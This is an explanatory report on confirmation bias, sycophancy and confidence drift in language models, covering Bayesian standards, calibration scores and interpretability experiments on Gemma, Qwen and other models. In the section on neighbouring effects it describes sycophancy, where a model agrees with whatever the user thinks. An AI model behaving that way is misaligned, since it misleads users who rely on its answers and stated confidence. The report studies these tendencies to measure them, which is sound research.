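# Confirmation bias and confidence drift in language models: how they are measured and whether they come from training data

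## What are confirmation bias and confidence drift?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or remember evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than sixty years, and researchers now look for it and related biases in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can express confidence in an answer as a probability that it is correct. That confidence sometimes changes when the evidence does not justify it, and this report calls a systematic change of this kind confidence drift.

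In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for various cities, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question, said that another model had also answered but showed "xx" in place of its answer, and asked for a final choice. One version of this prompt also hid Gemma's first answer, while the other showed it. Neither version added any information about the city, so Gemma's confidence in its first answer should not have changed. Confidence stayed within 0.001 of its original level on average when the first answer was hidden, but ended up 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was shown.

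Strictly speaking, this is not confirmation bias, because Gemma had no evidence to treat unfairly. Research on people helps show what would count, since the term has a longer history there, though also a fair amount of dispute.

### Confirmation bias in people

Much of that research goes back to an experiment in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two, and then propose triples that fitted their guess. Those triples also fitted the real rule, so the experimenter kept answering yes and people grew confident in the wrong rule.

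Only six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which runs the same game on language models. Wason also compared how often people tried triples that contradicted their current guess with how often they tried triples that fitted it. Participants whose first announcement was right tried 1.79 contradicting triples for every fitting one, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

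*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that much of this behaviour comes from a positive test strategy, rather than from reluctance to be proved wrong. People using this strategy try the cases that they expect to have the property in question. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the guess overlaps with the truth. If the guess is "goes up by two" and the true rule is "goes up", every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so a positive test can never reveal the error. Wason designed his game to have this feature. If the true rule were instead "consecutive even numbers", the guess would be too broad, and only a positive test could reveal the error. For example, 1-3-5 fits the guess but not the rule.

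Outside the laboratory nobody knows in advance which of these situations they are in, but Klayman and Ha showed that rough sizes are enough to choose a test. Let p(t) be the share of all cases that really have the property, and p(h) the share that the hypothesis picks out. A positive test refutes the hypothesis with probability z⁺, the share of picked cases that lack the property. A negative test refutes it with probability z⁻, the share of unpicked cases that have the property. These are related by

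z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h).

If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the property does, p(h) is close to p(t), the first two terms nearly cancel, and z⁺ is roughly z⁻ × (1 − p(t))/p(t). When fewer than half of cases have the property, the fraction is larger than one, so positive tests are more likely to reveal a mistake.

Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory is a list of risk factors that also picks out 100 people, 60 of whom are ill. Examining someone on the list reveals an error in the theory 40% of the time, because 40 of those 100 people are healthy. Examining someone off the list reveals an error only about 0.4% of the time, because 40 of the other 9,900 people are ill. A doctor who looks mainly at people on the list is therefore looking where refutations are easiest to find, not avoiding them.

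So a preference for testing expected cases is weak evidence of bias on its own. It becomes a fault when the hypothesis is much narrower than the truth, as in Wason's game, and the tester keeps testing expected cases anyway. Klayman and Ha thought that people use this strategy as an all-purpose default, even where it fails.

Bias can affect how people use evidence as well as how they look for it. In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological work, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for several habits that share an "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". A barrister who builds a one-sided case on purpose does not have the bias in this sense. People can show the bias when they defend beliefs they care about, but they also show it with hypotheses they are indifferent to, and Nickerson insists that an adequate account has to cover both. Researchers can at least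 look for the unmotivated kind in language models without first deciding whether a model wants anything.

*Biased search* affects which evidence people look for. Nickerson describes experiments in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. They tended to ask questions to which a yes would look like strong support, but introverts would answer some of these in much the same way as extroverts. The answers then seemed to support whichever type the questioner had started with.

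*Biased weighing* concerns how people evaluate evidence they already have. In the best-known study, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against, two purported studies of whether it deters crime, one concluding that it does and the other that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported that their beliefs had moved further in that direction. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their prior beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result.

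*Biased memory* is harder to separate from the other two. Nickerson reviews work by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults had to recall their theories and the evidence they had seen. They were likely to remember the evidence as fitting the theory better than it had, sometimes because they misremembered the evidence and sometimes because they misremembered the theory.

Mixed evidence now seems to drive people apart less reliably than the capital punishment study has often been taken to prove. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later article in *Psychological Science*, found that genuine polarisation, a move from a moderate position to a more extreme one, happens but is uncommon. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argued that polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. Their argument has some merit, because a person with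 good grounds for a belief also has some grounds for suspecting an error in a study that contradicts it. Calling an update biased therefore requires a standard for how far the evidence *should* have moved that person, which a before-and-after comparison does not supply.

Some experiments avoid the difficulty by using evidence that should not change anyone's confidence. In the bead experiments that Nickerson reports, people saw a few beads drawn from a bag and judged which of two mixtures it contained. Even when the colour drawn was equally likely from either mixture, their confidence in the one they favoured could rise. This is the nearest human parallel to the result with Gemma and the blanked-out advice, although the beads, unlike the advice, looked like evidence.

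### Neighbouring effects

Several other tendencies also make a model change its answer too little or its confidence too much, and research on language models does not always distinguish between them.

Choice-supportive bias means becoming more confident in an option because one has chosen it, without new evidence. The term comes from research on human decisions, where people come to think better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected. Kumaran and colleagues use it to describe the Gemma result. They also tested for confirmation bias by giving the model advice that agreed or disagreed with its first answer. A model with confirmation bias should give too much weight to agreement. Gemma instead gave far too much weight to disagreement, so they concluded that they had found no confirmation bias, at least under their conditions. They noted that the test could have missed it when the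 first answer was visible, because confidence was already so close to its maximum that extra weight on agreement could hardly have shown up.

Anchoring is a pull towards early information, whoever supplied it. The entry *Confirmation bias* on BehavioralEconomics.com lists anchoring and primacy among the unmotivated processes related to confirmation bias. Primacy means giving early evidence more weight than late evidence. Nickerson describes an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme in which people watched 60 draws of coloured chips and judged which of two urns they came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the last 30 favoured the other by the same amount, so by the end both urns were equally likely. People still leaned towards the urn that the early draws had favoured. An experimenter can distinguish anchoring from choice-supportive bias by attributing the earlier answer to someone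 else, which should not weaken anchoring.

Sycophancy is agreement with the user, whatever the user thinks. It can make a model seem stubborn when the user shares its first opinion and too easily swayed when the user does not. Kumaran and colleagues describe the typical pattern as symmetrical, with the model giving too much weight to both agreement and disagreement from the user. Whether a model gives in to an objection or stands firm is therefore not enough to establish whether it has confirmation bias, which also depends on whose opinion the evidence favoured and how good the evidence was.

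### How far evidence should move confidence

The usual standard for updating beliefs is Bayes' rule, which specifies how a probability should change given new information. The probability before the update is called the prior, and the one after it is the posterior. Experimenters compare actual judgments with those of an ideal observer, a calculation that applies the rule exactly.

Suppose a model has chosen B over A with a confidence of 0.75. An adviser who is right 70% of the time now says that the answer is A. There are two ways in which this could have come about. The answer is B and the adviser has slipped, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. Or the answer is A and the adviser is right, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. Nothing else is compatible with what has happened, so confidence in B should become the first figure's share of the total:

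0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175) = 0.5625.

The model should become much less confident but still answer B. Switching to A would be an overreaction. If the adviser had said B, the same calculation would give 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.075) = 0.875. Confidence should stay at 0.75 if the adviser is right half the time, whatever the advice, or if the adviser's answer is replaced by "xx".

In the example, before the adviser speaks, the chance of hearing "B" is 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.6, and the chance of hearing "A" is 0.4. The average of the two possible posteriors is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.75, which is exactly the prior. Someone who updates correctly may end up more or less sure of B, but cannot *expect* to end up more sure. If updates repeatedly lean in a direction that can be predicted from the starting opinion alone, something other than evidence is influencing them. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and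 colleagues, 2025) uses this property to detect what it calls belief entrenchment in models' reasoning.

### Three time scales of drift

Confidence can drift over very different stretches of time, and the standard for judging it is not quite the same in each.

Confidence can change even within a single answer, because many models write out their reasoning before they commit to a conclusion. A rise in confidence can be justified. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper gets no new information from outside but is right to be more confident afterwards, and a model that works through a calculation is in a similar position. He et al. make the related point that it is hard to tell from any single example whether an update in favour of the prior is justified or biased. Detecting drift therefore means looking across many questions for a pattern that good reasoning would not produce.

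Confidence can drift over the turns of a conversation, as the model answers, the user or another model replies, and the model answers again. The ideal observer is most useful here because an experimenter can control what each turn contains. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, made up an adviser's answers and accuracy, so they could calculate the correct response to its advice. Confidence can also drift downwards, as when a mild objection lowers it far below the Bayesian figure.

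The longest period over which confidence can drift is training, when developers adjust a model over many steps. Asking successive versions the same questions shows whether confidence has changed. Bayes' rule is of little direct help in judging whether the change is justified, because nobody can list everything the training data implied about each question. A model should become more confident as it learns, but researchers can check whether its confidence has risen faster than its accuracy.

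In all of these settings, "belief" means what a model expresses, either in words or in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Like He and colleagues, who say they use the word loosely, this report sets aside the question of whether models hold beliefs as humans do. Evidence that a model behaves like a biased person also does not show that it has the same reasons.

### Calibration and how to score it

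Comparing a model with an ideal observer shows whether its confidence changed by the right amount, but the comparison assumes the starting confidence was correct. If the initial 0.75 was wrong, the updated confidence will be wrong too, even if the model updates perfectly. Calibration measures whether the confidence values themselves match the model's accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 75% of the answers given a confidence of 0.75 are correct.

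People's confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. Nickerson reports that overconfidence is more common than underconfidence in studies of human judgement, but accepts that some of it comes from how experimenters choose their questions. A quiz full of questions with misleading clues will make people look overconfident. Weather forecasters do comparatively well, and researchers have attributed this to the constant, immediate feedback forecasters get.

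The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a confidence of 0.6, and gets 30 right in each group. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

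The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, calculated from individual answers rather than groups. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. For the 100 answers above, the score is 0.285.

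The two measures can disagree. Here are three imaginary models that each get 60 answers out of 100 right:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half the answers and 0.6 for the rest, with 30 right in each half | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 for every right answer and 0.2 for every wrong one | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The model in the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help you tell which answers are right. The model in the bottom row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet it has the worst ECE of the three because its confidence is too low on right answers and too high on wrong ones. For comparison, Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.15 for a real model, Gemma 3 12B, on their city questions, after rescaling its raw confidences to lower the ECE.

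ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A gap of 0.3 counts the same either way, so a rising ECE shows that calibration has worsened but not whether confidence rose or fell. The 0.21 in the Gemma case comes from a related score that keeps the sign of the gap and compares the model's confidence with the ideal observer's instead of with accuracy.

### The stages of training

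Investigating where these tendencies come from requires knowing how developers train a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been specifically trained as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner, using example instructions, human judgements of which answers are better, or rewards for solving problems.

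Either pretraining or post-training could plausibly teach a model to hold its opinions too firmly or drop them too quickly. He and colleagues note that models have learned patterns of human reasoning from human text, which would include the bad patterns. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes Gemma's excessive response to contradiction, and they suggest testing models that have not had this training. Comparing a base model with its post-trained successor is the natural way to separate the effects of the two stages, but the layout of a conversation also affects confidence. In the Gemma experiment, leaving one earlier answer in the prompt raised confidence by about 0.21 with no change in training.

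## How is a language model's confidence read?

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by looking at the probabilities with which it picks its words, asking it how sure it is, or repeating a question to see whether the answer changes. These methods often give different results for the same answer, so the meaning of a reported rise in confidence depends on the method used.

### Token probabilities

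A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can read the model's confidence in each option from the probability of the token that stands for it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked models who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They gave the numbered options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and instructed the model to reply with a single number. If a model gives "2" a probability of 0.8, its confidence in Sugeno is 0.8.

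The conversion from scores to probabilities uses the softmax function. If the options have logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of option i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T)).

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. T = 1 gives the raw probabilities. With logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first option has a raw probability of 0.81, which falls to 0.55 when T = 2. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on a separate set of questions, then use it in the experiment. The most probable option is the same at every temperature, so temperature scaling corrects the general level of confidence but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

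Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect.

Confidence is harder to read from a free answer than from a multiple-choice one. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that a multiple-choice question concentrates the uncertainty on one choice, while a free answer spreads it over a sequence of tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes one option, which is to multiply the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, but this tends to give longer answers lower scores. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of only 0.35. The geometric mean, which would be 0.9 here, avoids that problem. Both methods treat "the UK" and "United Kingdom"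 as different answers, so a model that splits its probability between them looks unsure of the country.

Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question, but 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Accuracy was the same in both cases because the answers hadn't changed.

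The second token reading separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first, with an AUROC of 0.757 compared with 0.568, so the difference was more than a change of scale. The models' stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.702. Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, had much of the effect, probably because the model can begin its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a short answer improbable even if the model's confidence in it is high.

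Token probability is also harder to interpret in reasoning models. By the end of a long chain of reasoning, the text has often already settled the answer, so the answer's token probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning was poor. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to avoid this by cutting the reasoning off after 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. On hard exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled on an answer by then, and the AUROC was about 0.52. Waiting until the reasoning had finished raised it only to 0.58.

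### Asking whether the answer is true

An experimenter can instead show the model a question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of "A". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, known as P(True), in 2022. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) applies it by requesting the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens and looking up the probability of "true". The method is useful because it reduces a free answer of any length to a single choice between two tokens.

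P(True) still needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. It also measures the model's judgement of an answer that has already been written, so a model that tends to label the answers it is given as true would have a high P(True) for its mistakes too.

### Percentages and verbal categories

The easiest way to read a model's confidence is to ask for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the prompt "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" and asks for a number from 0 to 100. This works on any chatbot, but the numbers are often inaccurate. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared five models' stated confidence with their accuracy and token probabilities on the same questions. On average, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

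Models asked to rate their confidence use only a few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68%, but only 79% of the answers it rated 100 were right.

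A ceiling like this is a serious problem for measuring drift. Gemini's confidence started at 100 on 68% of questions and could not rise there, so its average could go up only through the other 32%. If a model mostly chooses between 95 and 100, a small internal change may also leave its answer the same on one question but move it five points on another.

Small models give even more of their confidence ratings near the top of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a minimal prompt asks for a percentage. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that such ratings are invalid rather than badly calibrated, because they vary too little between questions for calibration to be possible. Reasoning does not reliably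 fix this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that their ratings were also clustered when their answers were wrong.

The choice of scale makes some difference. Dai and Wang measured how much of the information available for telling right answers from wrong ones reached the stated confidence, with 1 as the ideal. All the models they tested did better with a scale from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. But models adapted badly when the scale ran from 60 to 100, and still gave numbers near the top. A reply of 95 is only 87.5% of the way up that scale, so a habit of answering 95 produces a different confidence. Dai and Wang suggest that the frequency of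 round numbers in training text may contribute to such habits.

A model can also report its confidence in words instead of numbers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B each question with its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each label covers a tenth of the probability scale, and researchers use the midpoint as the score, so "Almost certain" counts as 0.95. On 7,858 trivia questions, the labels had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.16 and 0.73 for percentages on a similar number of questions, so neither format was clearly better. Labels hide changes within a category, such as a move from 0.81 to 0.89.

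In some models, however, the format of the confidence question matters a great deal. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B for its confidence as a percentage, it replied "100" for more than 98% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark. Asking for labels instead produced enough variation to analyse.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the most common answer appears. If seven answers out of ten are "Sugeno", the confidence is 0.7. The prompt does not have to mention confidence, and the experimenter does not need access to the model's probabilities.

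A model with a firm misconception will repeat it every time, so measuring confidence by the agreement between its answers will give a score of complete confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with other measures of confidence for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for verbal confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With only 50 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, and verbal confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep if the model could skip the rest. On competition mathematics problems, every measure was weak, and the researchers could extract a verbal confidence for only 3 of 50 problems.

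Using agreement between samples to study drift also takes many samples, because the experimenter needs a fresh set at every point in the conversation. With ten samples per point, the experimenter can only detect changes in steps of 0.1.

### Judging how sure a text sounds

A second model can rate the response's tone, given a prompt such as "From 0 to 100, how certain does the writer of this passage sound?" Researchers can use this method on old transcripts, or on long arguments in which the original model never gave a number.

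Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a judge to check trivia answers for hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably". It found none, so they could rule out hedging as the source of the differences in confidence they were studying. The check also shows a limit of the method, since a judge can't read confidence from the tone of a one-word answer.

Ratings of a longer text's tone measure the impression that the text makes. That impression may be what matters to a reader, but it is not a probability, so it cannot be compared directly with accuracy. A model may also write cautiously because developers have trained it to be polite, and the judge may have its own standard for what sounds cautious.

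### When does a model form its verbal confidence?

Verbal confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, is often the only practical measure of its confidence, so it would help to know how the model produces that number. The model might work it out only when asked, or it might evaluate the answer while producing it and retrieve the result later.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested these possibilities by changing Gemma 3 27B's internal activity. Gemma processes each token through 62 layers, using information only from that token and earlier ones. The prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, the instructions for rating confidence, and a colon, after which Gemma gave its rating. Any confidence stored at the line break must have formed without the request for a rating, because that request came later in the prompt.

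Researchers computed the average difference in a model's activity between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted that difference at particular positions. Doing this at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Doing it at the final colon also changed the rating, but in later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

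In another experiment, researchers copied Gemma's activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Gemma's confidence rating fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Copying from another high-confidence question did not cause a comparable fall, so the activity at the line break seems to contain information about confidence as well as about the content of the answer.

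Finally, they used a shorter prompt and blocked the colon's access to earlier parts of the text. Blocking the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed it about 21% of the time. This suggests that Gemma retrieves a stored evaluation rather than making a new one, although 21% is low enough that the information may also reach the colon by other routes. In the longer prompt, blocking the line break had no such effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to the instructions in between. They therefore describe retrieval as the dominant mechanism, but not the only one. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

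The same experiments tested whether verbal confidence merely reflects token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Interfering with the position just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, did not affect the rating.

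The authors take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. The evaluation is certainly different, but it was not more accurate. The verbal ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. So most of the additional 38% must be something other than additional information about correctness.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

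A model's confidence may reflect its readiness to stand by its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that confidence helps determine whether a model answers at all. They measured the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. Confidence predicted abstention, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. Verbal confidence improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

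To test for causation, they altered Gemma's internal activity on 500 of the questions. Gemma abstained less when they pushed this activity towards high confidence and more when they pushed it towards low confidence. But they defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining. The direction they pushed in may therefore have included some preference for abstaining itself, which makes the result less surprising.

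In the later paper, Kumaran compared how well confidence predicts abstention with how well it predicts correctness. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a further decision would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would show it to a fictitious user, or to abstain. For each confidence reading, Kumaran measured both predictions by AUROC and took the difference.

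Across four models answering without reasoning (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) and two sets of questions, the median difference was 0.13 for verbal categories and 0.02 for token probabilities. Verbal categories were also worse at identifying correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 compared with 0.62 to 0.80. In four reasoning models, the median difference for verbal confidence was 0.16, and it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But in these models, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them.

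There is a less interesting explanation for the difference. Suppose verbal confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below 0.6. Confidence would then predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly.

Kumaran tested this by removing the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). It should have been mostly noise if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, and it should have predicted both outcomes if it contained evidence about correctness that token probabilities had missed. Removing the part of token probabilities that verbal confidence could predict left a remainder that predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

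This is good evidence that verbal confidence reflects more than an estimate of correctness, though the design leaves some doubt about what else it reflects. The prompts for the confidence rating and the final decision both showed the model its previous answer, but the prompt for the token probabilities didn't. Some of what the rating and the decision share could be a reaction to seeing that answer again. Kumaran got similar results without the final prompt's warning to be careful, but that doesn't address this possibility.

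Experiments inside Gemma 4 31B support the link with commitment. A simple classifier applied to the model's activity just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, compared with 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Kumaran isolated the part of the activity related to verbal confidence but not to token probabilities. Pushing that part towards low confidence increased abstention. This separation was not practical in Gemma 3, where the two kinds of confidence corresponded to almost the same direction of activity.

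### A circuit that raises stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Their internal measure of confidence was the average logit of several high ratings minus the average logit of several low ones.

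Researchers selected questions that the model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. In many cases the model became much less confident. The researchers used these cases to trace the model's preference for high ratings to a small group of components, mainly in the middle and later layers. On two of the datasets, cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of that preference.

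A further experiment with Qwen tested whether these components respond to whether an answer is correct. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer ("politician"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an irrelevant phrase of similar length ("board game"). Across the questions, the internal measure fell by 8.50 with correct answers, 7.71 with plausible wrong ones and 8.68 with irrelevant ones. Correctness made little difference to the drop, so the high confidence seems to have depended on the answer being the model's own. Separate experiments are needed to establish that tendency.

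Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which inserting the truth lowered the models' confidence, so this result does not show that confidence is completely independent of correctness. In other cases, inserting the truth raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. The models were also much smaller than the Gemma models, although a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave similar results.

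Intervening on ten components greatly improved calibration in some cases. For Llama on one set of questions, replacing their activity with an average reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018. A gentler intervention had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 rather than 0.161), so the intervention with the lower ECE did not produce the more useful confidence. Simply rescaling the stated numbers, without changing the model, reduced the ECE to 0.008. The intervention is therefore more useful as evidence about causes than as a way to calibrate a model.

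The result still depended on the wording of the prompt. The internal measure fell by 7.07 with Zhao and colleagues' original prompt, by 10.63 when they asked "How certain are you that it is correct?", and by 3.35 when they asked how likely the answer was to be accurate. With that last wording, only six of the ten most important components stayed the same.

### What a rise in confidence can mean

Suppose a model's confidence in an answer rises from 0.80 to 0.90 during a conversation, with no new evidence. The model may now estimate a higher chance that the answer is correct. But it may only have become more likely to commit to the answer, or the preceding text may have made the answer's words easier to predict.

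Token readings are especially open to this last effect, which could be called fluency. In Kim and Kang's experiment, each model gave two answers to the same question under different prompts. After the question alone, the two answers' token scores differed by only 0.008. After the prompt that had produced one of the answers, that answer scored 0.187 higher. A conversation changes the context at every turn, so a rise in token probability is weak evidence that the model's assessment has changed. A control prompt of the same length and layout helps account for this effect, as the hidden-answer prompt did in the Gemma experiment on city latitudes.

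The greater worry with verbal confidence is that a rating may partly measure commitment (how ready the model is to stand by its answer) as well as the probability that the answer is correct. An ideal observer follows Bayes' rule, which specifies only how that probability should change. A rating that partly measures commitment can therefore differ from the Bayesian figure even if the model weighed the evidence correctly. It would still mislead a user who takes it as a probability, which is what the prompt asked for.

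Combining readings makes it easier to tell these cases apart. If stated confidence rises and the model abstains less, but token probabilities under a fixed prompt stay the same, commitment is the more likely explanation. If confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong ones, the model has probably become better at assessing its answers. An experiment with a single reading can show that the reading drifted, but rarely why.

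| Reading | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to probabilities, through open weights or an interface that reports them | Changes with the preceding text |
| P(True) | The same access and a second prompt | May reflect a tendency to approve of the displayed answer |
| Verbal percentage | One extra request | Clusters at a few high numbers and partly tracks commitment |
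| Verbal category | One extra request with a list of labels | Hides small changes and partly tracks commitment |
| Agreement among samples | Many answers to each question | Treats a repeated mistake as certainty |
| Judgement of tone | A second model and a text long enough to judge | Measures how sure the text sounds, not how likely the answer is to be right |

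## Does a model trust an answer more because it gave it?

When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's answers with different ones, its confidence seemed to depend partly on whether an answer was its own. But the replacement changed both the answer and its source. A better test keeps the answer the same and changes only whether it is presented as the model's own.

Kumaran and colleagues let a model answer a question, then either hid that answer from it or showed it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed identical answers in either the model's part of a conversation or the user's. In both studies, models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own, though the experiments differ enough that they may not measure quite the same thing.

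### Hiding the first answer

The result with Gemma 3 12B and the blanked-out advice comes from a larger experiment. The wrong latitude in each question was 50% higher or lower than the true one, and Gemma answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice from the made-up adviser, another language model, was the same answer, the opposite answer or "xx", and the adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. These combinations make 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

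This design would not work with people, because they remember the answer they just gave and their second judgement is never free of it. Gemma's only record of the first turn is the text in its prompt, so replacing the answer with "xx" removes that answer completely.

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities. They always measured it for the option Gemma chose first, even if it later switched, so a final confidence of 0.2 means that Gemma ended up favouring the other option.

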